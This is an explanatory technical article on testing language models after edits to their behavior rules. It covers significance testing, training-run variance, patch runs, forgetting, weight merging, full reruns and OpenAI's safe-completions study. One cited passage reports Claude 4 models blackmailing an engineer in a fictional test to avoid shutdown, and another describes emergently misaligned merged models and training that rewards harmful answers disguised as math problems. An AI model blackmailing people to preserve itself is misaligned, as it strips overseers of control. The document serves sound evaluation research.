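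Most of this work used one answer per question, so some flips were due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates chance variation in which questions are in the test from chance variation in the model's answers to each question. In paired comparisons, the variation in answers is usually larger, and averaging several answers per question reduces it.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had models answer 2,000 questions ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. The new version did worse on physics and better on law, psychology and economics. A comparison using one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

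Retesting would take less work if developers could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's confidence predicts this, expecting low-confidence answers to break more often. It worked fairly well for multiple-choice exam questions, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 across five updates. On one coding benchmark, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, at best a little better than guessing. Developers therefore still need to retest coding problems that the old model solved confidently.

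*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to a change in behavior, teaching a model to abstain from unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers it gives up. The only new output is an abstention, so the model can break a correct answer only by withholding it. Most behavior edits can break answers in many more ways.

### How many prompts a 2-point drop requires

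Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If each model answers each question once, it is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here d is the share of verdicts that change, and δ is the drop the developer wants to detect. The 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a 2-point drop, δ is 0.02:

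| Comparison | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Same prompts, 5% of verdicts change | 980 |
| Same prompts, 10% change | 1,960 |
| Same prompts, 20% change | 3,920 |
| Different prompts for each model, both about 75% correct | 7,360 per model |

Detecting a 1-point drop takes four times as many prompts as detecting a 2-point drop. If the new model is exactly as good as the old one, ruling out a 2-point loss takes as many prompts as detecting one. If the new model has lost 1 point, the developer needs four times that many to show that the loss is below 2 points.

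Singh compares two compressed versions of a model that scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 math problems. One version solved 9.1% of the problems that the other missed, and the other solved 8.5% that the first missed, where both percentages are of all 1,000 problems. Singh calculates that 1,000 problems were too few to show that the versions are within 2 points of each other, which would take 2,730 even with the 90% interval that is standard for such tests.

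Some popular benchmarks are much smaller, such as HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models, with one answer per problem, can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When a reading test has many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get several wrong. On one such benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same problem arises if a developer writes 2,000 prompts by rewording 100.

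### False alarms across a large suite

If the change caused no real losses, 300 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would still show about 15 by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a loss counts only if its p-value is below 0.00017. Each test then needs about three times as many prompts to keep the same chance of detecting a real loss. Controlling the false discovery rate, as Pope and colleagues did for their descriptions, is less strict.

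This problem affects ordinary model comparisons too. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant after correction.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks into one decision. The first pools all the broken and fixed answers, which works best for detecting a small loss spread over many tasks. The second takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and calculates how often chance would produce evidence that strong somewhere in the suite. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values and is a compromise between the other two. For the apology edit, a developer could use pooling to look for a general decline and the second method to detect damage to a single ability, such as tool use.

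Requiring non-inferiority on every benchmark can lead a developer to reject a model that is no worse than the old one. Suppose the two models are equally good, and each of 20 independent benchmarks has an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The chance that all 20 do is about 1% (0.8²⁰), so the developer would almost always reject the new model. Larger tests reduce this risk, as does choosing a few main benchmarks in advance.

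*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for false alarms by comparing two sets of responses from the same model, and it also compares sets known to differ. It cites a 2026 study by Messing in which standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about 33% of the time.

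### Variation between training runs

All these calculations compare two particular checkpoints. If the developer retrained the new model with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples, its scores would change.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model they had trained to reason in Greek before discovering how much its score depended on the random seed. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. In the low-scoring run, the model also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. They calculate that reliably detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11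 runs of each configuration.

Other studies measured less variation between runs. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and most standard deviations between runs were 1 to 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and below 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be more stable, but these studies trained on different tasks, so model size might not explain the differences.

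*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found a statistically significant difference between two amounts of training data, but the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds. An average over runs can also mislead. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) trained a small classifier many times and found that the runs split into a successful group and a failed one. The average fell between the two groups, where almost no run scored.

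A developer who only wants to know whether the checkpoint they plan to release is worse can ignore variation between training runs, because users will get only that checkpoint. But the variation matters for deciding whether the rule edit caused the loss. If the standard deviation between runs was 1 point for each of Mu and colleagues' models, the interval for the effect of the rules on MMLU widens to −2.1 to 5.1 points. And if a retrained model without apologies loses 5 points in math, training again under the same rule with another seed might recover them.

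### What behavior training costs in capability

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by safety training an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in performance after safety training, and attributes the whole drop to that training. But a measured drop also includes chance and the effects of any further training, so attributing it to the safety data requires a placebo run.

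*Safety Tax* (2025) gave models safety training after they had learned to reason, and accuracy fell on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on safety examples with written reasoning, but it also lowered accuracy more. The apology edit could cause a similar loss because its new examples are short refusals.

The loss of capability seems to depend on how developers train the model. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also examines reasoning models trained to refuse harmful requests, and reports that training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, avoids the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other ways to reduce it, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or freezing the weights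 that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic data about AI behavior during pretraining, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models to reason in the language of the question, with no obvious loss of accuracy. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while the trained ones used the question's language about 98% of the time. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5 on the Greek test, compared with 77.2 for the original model. But scores varied so much between seeds that this comparison can't rule out a loss of several points.

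The 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other. For a rule edit, that means testing abilities on the same checkpoint that passed the behavior tests. An earlier checkpoint might score better at math only because it hasn't yet learned the new behavior, such as no longer apologizing.

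## Training on from the released model, and merging weights

The errors a new checkpoint is likely to make depend partly on how the developer produced it. The quickest method is a patch run, which continues training from the released model. A developer can also train several edits separately and merge the weights. Both methods take far less compute than repeating post-training, and both start from weights already trained on the old rule.

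### The steps of a patch run

For the apology edit, a patch run might go like this:

1. The developer loads the released checkpoint and keeps a frozen copy for comparison.
2. They collect prompts where the edited rule applies, such as requests for malware, and boundary cases, such as messages about self-harm.
3. They mix in earlier training tasks, such as coding and tax questions. They remove or rewrite the old hard refusals, which would teach the model to apologize again.
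4. They train with a reward for following the current rules and a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.
5. They test checkpoints along the way and stop soon after the model follows the new rule.

The training in step 4 maximizes the objective that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write as

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models respond to a prompt:

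KL(new, old) = sum over responses of P(new) × ln(P(new) / P(old))

P(new) and P(old) are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. The divergence is zero if the models are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If training solved this problem exactly, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Chen and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05. The probability of a rewarded response relative to an unrewarded one would then grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the penalty does little to limit changes that increase the reward.

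Responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions relative to each other. In the earlier example of 100 hard refusals, 20 were plain and warm, and 30 were plain and curt. If training removes every apologetic refusal and keeps that ratio, the share of warm refusals falls from 60% to 40%, even though the penalty worked as designed.

### What the safeguards miss

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it can miss |
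|---|---|---|
| Boundary cases | Replies just outside the rule | Boundaries that nobody thought of |
| Earlier tasks | Abilities and rules in the mix | Anything outside the mix |
| Distance penalty | Average behavior on the training prompts | Large changes on rare prompts |
| Stopping early | Behaviors that change slowly | Side effects that appear as fast as the edit |

A toy model illustrates the case for mixing earlier tasks into the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model that blends an old behavior with a new one. Supervised training on the new behavior alone drives the old one's share to zero. If 20% of the data shows the old behavior, its share settles at 20%. A real model can learn to apologize in some conversations and not in others, but when it can't tell which kind of conversation it is in, the proportions in the data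 will matter.

The distance penalty has a blind spot because it is an average. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is about self-harm, and the share of cold replies to those prompts rises from 5% to 60%. If every reply counts as either warm or cold, the divergence on those prompts is

0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.95) = 1.14

Averaged over all the prompts, that is about 0.001. If hard refusals make up a tenth of the mix and the share of them that apologize falls from 90% to 5%, the intended change adds 0.2 to the average, so nobody would notice the extra 0.001. If the mix contains no self-harm prompts, the penalty doesn't cover them. A developer can avoid some of these problems by calculating the divergence separately for each group of prompts.

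The usual penalty, KL(new, old), also stays small when a behavior disappears. If the old model mentioned a crisis line in 10% of certain replies and the new one never does, the penalty is only ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11. The reverse divergence, KL(old, new), would be infinite.

Stopping early limits the total change, but side effects can appear quickly. Hunter and colleagues measured spillover after at most 15 steps of reinforcement learning.

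### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions or tool use, with dozens of training settings, and tested each resulting model on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the other benchmarks, even without a distance penalty. Supervised fine-tuning matched it on the new skill only by losing much more on the other benchmarks.

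Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two families of models. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, where a negative loss is a gain:

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
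| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The tests elsewhere included two sets of safety prompts, so the results are more relevant to behavior rules. But the table gives averages over several tests, so gains on other tasks could mask a loss on safety.

Chen and colleagues also ran a chat benchmark, on which the original model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. It won none after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

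Both groups attribute the difference to the source of the training responses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it has just generated, so each update mostly adjusts the probabilities of outputs it already produces. Supervised examples can shift it toward a very different style. Chen and colleagues checked other explanations and found that removing the distance penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, and that a simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation caused about as little forgetting.

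Supervised training can also limit forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new training examples at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Examples that the original model wrote once, before training, weren't enough. Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task on handwritten digits, where they could calculate which correct answers were closest to the original model's behavior. Supervised training on those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

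How well the training examples match the model seems to matter a lot. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supervised training on examples written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. After this training, the smaller Qwen model even scored higher on a set of hard science questions than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

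The apology edit is hard to train with reinforcement learning because the released model rarely writes the refusals that the developer wants. Suppose only 2% of its hard refusals leave out the apology. If the developer samples five responses per prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, all five will apologize about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). When that happens, they get equal scores, and the model learns nothing about the rule from that prompt.

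The developer could start with a small set of plain refusals as supervised examples. The released model could write these refusals with the new rule in its system prompt, to keep them close to its own style.

Context distillation trains a model to behave without certain instructions or documents as it does with them. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used it to teach models facts from news articles. They compared versions that had lost no more than about 5 points on each of three benchmarks. One model answered 44.2% of questions about the new facts correctly after context distillation and 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite earlier work that used context distillation to teach a constitution, a task closer to a rule edit. Context distillation also copies any side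 effects the instructions have on the model's replies.

### Skills from post-training are the most exposed

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested common safeguards for supervised training. These are the scores, in percent, of Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on the news articles:

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
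| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |

LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, preserved the most but learned fewer of the new facts. The KL penalty helped much less. On Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following was lower with the penalty (64.9%) than without it (68.1%). But when Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on biomedical articles instead, LoRA did slightly worse on instruction following than ordinary fine-tuning.

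The abilities that declined were mostly those that post-training had improved. The correlation between a benchmark's gain from post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Behavior rules also come from post-training, so they may be lost in the same way. Hunter and colleagues' finding that traits drift back toward the base model supports this. But the articles contained new facts and no rules, and a patch trained with reinforcement learning might do less damage.

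### Predicting forgetting from distance

Developers would save a lot of testing if they could estimate how much a model had forgotten from how much its outputs had changed. Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring that change as KL(old, new), the divergence between the old and new models' output distributions, on the new task's prompts. They fitted a curve relating this measure to forgetting, and it accounted for 96% of the variation in their toy task and 71% in their language models. They consider it infeasible to measure the change on all past tasks because there are far too many.

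Other results are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the same divergence and forgetting, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, depending on the model, the data and the ability. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which the model trained with reinforcement learning moved further than the supervised one but forgot less.

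A large divergence is therefore a good reason to look for damage, but a small one doesn't justify skipping tests. Even a perfect predictor of average forgetting wouldn't identify which rule the model had forgotten.

### Suppressed behavior can come back

A model can stop doing something long before it loses the ability to do it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then continued training them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules, but it took orders of magnitude more training for them to lose the ability to interpret text that used those rules.

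Luo and colleagues saw the same two stages in a model trained on English and French. When they trained it further on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. If they put French back into the training data before then, the model recovered it immediately. If they did so later, it relearned French much less easily.

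In the experiments with the artificial language, the two stages also had different causes. The training text consistently pushed the model away from the missing rules, while random noise in the updates slowly damaged the representations. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time to lasting damage was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. If suppression takes 50 steps and damage begins after 5,000, halving the learning rate changes those figures to 100 and 20,000, which gives the developer many more steps in which to stop between the two. A penalty on the distance between the new and old weights also delayed or prevented the damage without slowing suppression.

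Suppression is enough for the apology edit, because the model must still be able to apologize in self-harm replies and letters to neighbors. Accidental losses may also be easy to repair at this stage. For example, if self-harm replies turn cold early in a patch run, a little training on warm ones might restore their warmth.

A model patched to stop apologizing in hard refusals could start again in an unfamiliar situation, or after a customer fine-tunes it on polite support chats. To test for this, a developer can put a few apologetic refusals in the prompt and see whether the model copies them, or train a copy of the patched model on ordinary polite text and count the steps until the apologies return. These tests matter more if the suppressed behavior is dangerous, such as giving instructions for building a weapon.

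The clearest evidence comes from small models and supervised training. In tests on two open coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), the two stages were distinct in only some cases.

### Patches on top of patches

If the developer patches the apology rule in March, the rule on medical advice in May and the rule on side effects in July, the later patches might undo the earlier ones.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied this question for facts in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* They wrote new facts directly into models' weights, fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions and checked which facts survived. Across 254 configurations, fine-tuning usually erased some edits, but the amount varied widely. With 100 facts and one editing method, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 99% to 98% in GPT-J, but from 86% to 23% in Llama 2. With another method and 1,000 facts,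 fine-tuning with LoRA lowered Llama 2's success rate from 93% to about 50%.

When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and trained only the rest, more edits disappeared than when they trained every layer.

These rates probably don't carry over to behavior rules. Each edit stored a single fact through a targeted change to the weights, while a patch run teaches one rule through many different prompts, which may make the rule more durable. The models were also fairly old. But since Luo and colleagues show that trained suppression can be reversed too, developers should keep the tests for every earlier edit in the regression suite.

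Small losses can also build up. If each new patch undid 2% of what remained of an earlier patch's effect, ten patches would undo about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The distance penalty won't prevent this if it measures each new model's distance only from the previous one. A developer can limit the total loss by also comparing each new model with the last one that passed a full set of tests. The mix of earlier tasks also needs to stay current. If the May patch reuses the original training data, every hard refusal in that data will still contain an apology.

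### How merging works

Developers can also train each edit separately from the same released model and then combine the results. For each run, they subtract the released weights from the trained ones. Researchers call the difference a task vector. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, write a merge of two edits in this form:

merged = released + a × (change from edit 1) + b × (change from edit 2)

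Setting a and b to 1 adds the changes, and setting both to 0.5 averages them.

Here is an invented model with only two weights. One run removes apologies from hard refusals, and the other makes answers shorter:

| Weight | Released | Apology run | Short-answer run | Changes added | Changes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

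Suppose hard refusals stop apologizing when the first weight is below 1.5, and self-harm replies keep their apology when the second weight is at least 0.5. The apology run passes both tests. The short-answer run doesn't have to change hard refusals, and it also keeps the self-harm apology. But adding the two runs' weight changes together lowers the second weight to 0.4, and the self-harm apology disappears. Averaging the changes keeps that apology but weakens the apology run's edit, so hard refusals still apologize.

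A model's behaviors depend on vast numbers of weights, and changes that look harmless separately can cause problems when combined. This may have happened when OpenAI combined separately tested changes in an update to GPT-4o.

Measuring how much the changes disagree won't always reveal the problem. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference as the variance between the weight changes. Both runs in the example lower the second weight by 0.3, so its interference is zero, even though that weight causes the failure. The same applies to drift that all the runs share, such as the colder replies Hunter and colleagues saw after training on many different traits, and merging the runs won't cancel it out.

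### What happens to behavior in a merge

Merging a few models often keeps most of what each had learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which merging pairs of task vectors retained 98.9% of the specialized models' performance. Merging all eight task vectors retained 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on all eight tasks together.

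Merging can also be used to restore safety behavior that fine-tuning has weakened. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for doing this.

But merging can also destroy a safety behavior that worked in one of the original models. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with four standard methods, weighting them equally:

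| Model | Correct harm level | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merges | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of their ability to classify. Choudhary and colleagues think this happened mainly because the refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the classification training, partly because it used about 29 times as much data. Even with equal amounts of data, three of the four methods got at most 10.5% of classifications right. The fourth got 20.0% right but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

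Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the original model, which scored 0.3%, probably rarely answered in the required format. The merged models may also have lost more of their ability to follow the format than their ability to recognize harm. The study covers only one small model and one pair of behaviors, but both behaviors had passed when tested alone.

The two weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The cosine is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for changes in opposite directions. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a value near zero as a favorable sign in its own merges, but Choudhary and colleagues' results show that a near-zero cosine can't replace a test of the behavior.

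Averaging a model's weights with those of an older version carries a similar risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending instruction-tuned models with their own base models, which lowered scores for avoiding toxic text to around the base models' level. A developer who blends a patched model with its predecessor to reduce side effects may also weaken the patch.

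#### Side effects that survive or disappear

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested how merging affects unintended behaviors from training. They merged pairs of models that gave bad medical or financial advice and had also become misaligned on unrelated questions. The merged models kept 83 to 96% of this broad misalignment. By the same logic, if the apology run and the short-answer run both make a model curt, their merge will probably be curt too.

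Merging with a harmless model removed the broad misalignment faster than the bad medical advice. In one merge that gave the harmless model 40% of the weight, 37% of the bad medical advice remained but only 10% of the broad misalignment. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions might think it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

Merging may also fail to produce behavior that needs joint training. Zhou and Rodolà merged two models trained on different tasks that involve reading another model's activations. They tested whether the merged model could identify a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. Neither original exceeded 9.5%, and no merge exceeded 12.6%, but a model trained on both tasks together reached 23.7%. Similarly, a distressed message that ends with a request for malware might need a reply that combines both parts of the apology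 policy, a combination that separate training runs may never have taught.

#### Prompt format and hidden interactions

Zhu and colleagues show that the format of the test prompts also matters. They predicted a merged model's behavior by adding the effects of the two changes on the scores the model gives to possible next words. They measured how far the actual merged model departed from this prediction, as a share of the merged model's total change from the original.

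On a set of public code prompts, merging code and safety training gave a result 6.9 percentage points higher than merging code and math training. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction format used in training, and grew to 12.5 points in a chat format that training hadn't used.

According to a cited companion study, the gap shrank because of the total change in the denominator, while the underlying interaction stayed the same. A small gap in the familiar format therefore doesn't show that the two edits have stopped affecting each other. A developer can reduce the risk of missing an interaction by testing a merge in several formats, including some that weren't in the training data.

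### ReCatcher

Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, built a regression testing tool for models that write Python. It takes a current model and a possible replacement, has each write ten solutions to every task, and compares them on correctness, code quality and speed. For most measures, it reports

(average faults in old model − average faults in new model) / number of tasks × 100

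so a positive number is an improvement. They used two benchmarks, HumanEval+ with 164 short algorithmic tasks and BigCodeBench with 1,140 more practical ones. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Update | Correctness: HumanEval+ | Correctness: BigCodeBench | Syntax: HumanEval+ | Syntax: BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | 2.0 | 3.4 | −12.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | 14.9 | 9.3 | −1.0 | −3.4 |
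| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | −18.7 | 6.7 | −9.0 | −30.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with coding models | 26.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 4.2 | −12.2 | −0.1 | −2.6 |

After training on Kotlin, another programming language, both models wrote correct Python more often but also made more syntax errors. The CodeLlama merge improved on BigCodeBench but was less often correct on the other benchmark's algorithmic tasks, a loss that a developer using only BigCodeBench would have missed. The DeepSeek-Coder merge improved on all four measures. Abbassi and colleagues suggest merging with models that are good at coding, which is plausible, but they tested only one merge of each kind.

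New releases had regressions too. GPT-4o left out necessary imports or declarations much more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench, a loss of 51.6 points. GPT-4o mini's code ran significantly slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks.

ReCatcher doesn't test behavior rules, and its correctness and syntax scores measure only net change, so fixed and broken answers cancel out. But a developer could use the same design to test a rule edit, with separate scores for apologies, warmth and needless refusals.

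### What each method leaves unverified

Passing the regression suite after a patch run doesn't show how the model behaves on rare prompts outside the suite, or whether the old behavior would return after more training. A placebo run can show which shifts came from the edit, but it can't detect shifts that the tests missed.

A merge raises another problem because it produces weights that nobody has trained or tested. Ten separately tested edits form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testing all of them is impractical, so the developer needs to choose one combination and run the full suite on it.

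In one of Zhou and Rodolà's merges, raising the harmless model's weight from 30% to 40% reduced the remaining broad misalignment from 37% to 10%. Earlier test results therefore no longer apply if a developer changes the merge proportions.

Neither method shows whether the developer's full training process teaches the new rule. If the original data still contains apologetic refusals, the next model trained from scratch may apologize again.

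## Rerunning the full post-training pipeline

A full rerun shows whether the developer's own training process teaches the new rule. Because a rerun is expensive, a developer may wait until a new model needs post-training anyway.

### The case for starting again

People who favor a rerun usually have these advantages in mind:

- The new rule is present from the start, so the model never learns to apologize in hard refusals.
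- The developer doesn't train the old rule first and the new one afterward, so there is no suppressed habit that could return.
- The result doesn't depend on a pile of patches that might undo one another.

Rerunning the full pipeline includes the new rule from the start of post-training, but the pretrained model was probably already trained on plenty of web text in which chatbots apologize. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how behavior learned in pretraining can persist after post-training. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining in situations the safety training didn't cover.

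A later experiment added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the same kind of chat. The model then improved somewhat faster on tests like the blackmail scenario, even though it never needed the tools. If a rerun trains the model on plain refusals only in chats, the model might still write "I'm sorry" when it is working as an agent and someone asks it to wipe a stranger's computer.

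A rerun also has stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested an extreme case. After teaching gpt-oss-20b a constitution that forbids helping with serious harm, the researchers rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. These are the shares of such requests that got a seriously harmful answer:

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
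|---|---|---|
| Without constitution training | 82% | about the same as the model below |
| With constitution training | 60% | about the same as the model above |
| With constitution training, and a reward for following it on some other prompts | lower than 60% | 65% |

Few developers would reward rule-breaking this directly, but a coding or chat stage could accidentally reward the old behavior. Testing a checkpoint after every stage would show which stage made the model stop following a rule.

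Patches can also contain repairs that the developer wants to keep. If a patch corrected the model's medical advice and nobody added its data to the main training mix, a rerun will bring the old mistakes back. The developer has to move every earlier patch into the main recipe before the rerun. Afterward, the tests for those patches show whether anything was left out.

### Separating the edit from the rerun

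A rerun changes the whole model, so all earlier test results, even those on subjects unrelated to apologies, no longer describe the model the developer plans to release. The old scores are still useful as a baseline.

It is also hard to tell which changes in behavior came from the edit. Training data, software and graders may have changed since the last full run, and even an identical recipe gives somewhat different results with a new random seed. The developer can address this by also running the updated pipeline with the old rule as a control.

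Suppose that 95% of the released model's self-harm replies are warm. The control rerun scores 90%, and the rerun with the new rule scores 89%. Then

total change (−6) = change from the rest of the pipeline (−5) + change from the edit (−1)

Without the control, the developer would probably attribute the whole 6-point drop to the missing apologies and spend weeks rewriting a rule that did little harm. The control helps find the cause, but it doesn't make the new model more acceptable, because users still get a model that scores 6 points lower. Running the control also doubles the cost of training, which is presumably why developers rarely publish such comparisons.

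### OpenAI's safe-completions experiment

OpenAI published one in August 2025, after a much bigger policy change than the apology edit. Its models had learned to refuse or comply depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this was with two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks material. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

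The new policy applies to the response instead. For illicit behavior, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions.

Yuan and colleagues changed both stages of post-training to match. For supervised fine-tuning, they taught the policy through context distillation and used a judge to filter out unsafe examples. The new model learned to choose between answering directly, giving a limited safe answer, and politely declining while suggesting alternatives.

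In reinforcement learning, the reward for each response was

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Here are invented scores for three replies to the question about car thieves:

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of common methods, with tips for protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
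| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying h and s matters because adding them would score the instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only weakly favor the refusal.

#### The controlled pair

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, one with the old refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both models had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data, so the refusal model served as a control rerun.

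They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four responses per prompt from each model. A grader marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. Another grader sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (could be legitimate or harmful).

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. The edit almost guaranteed this larger gain, because it asked for safety advice instead of a bare refusal, and the helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2.

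When results were broken down by topic, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think its extra failures were mostly minor, since its unsafe responses were less severe overall. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

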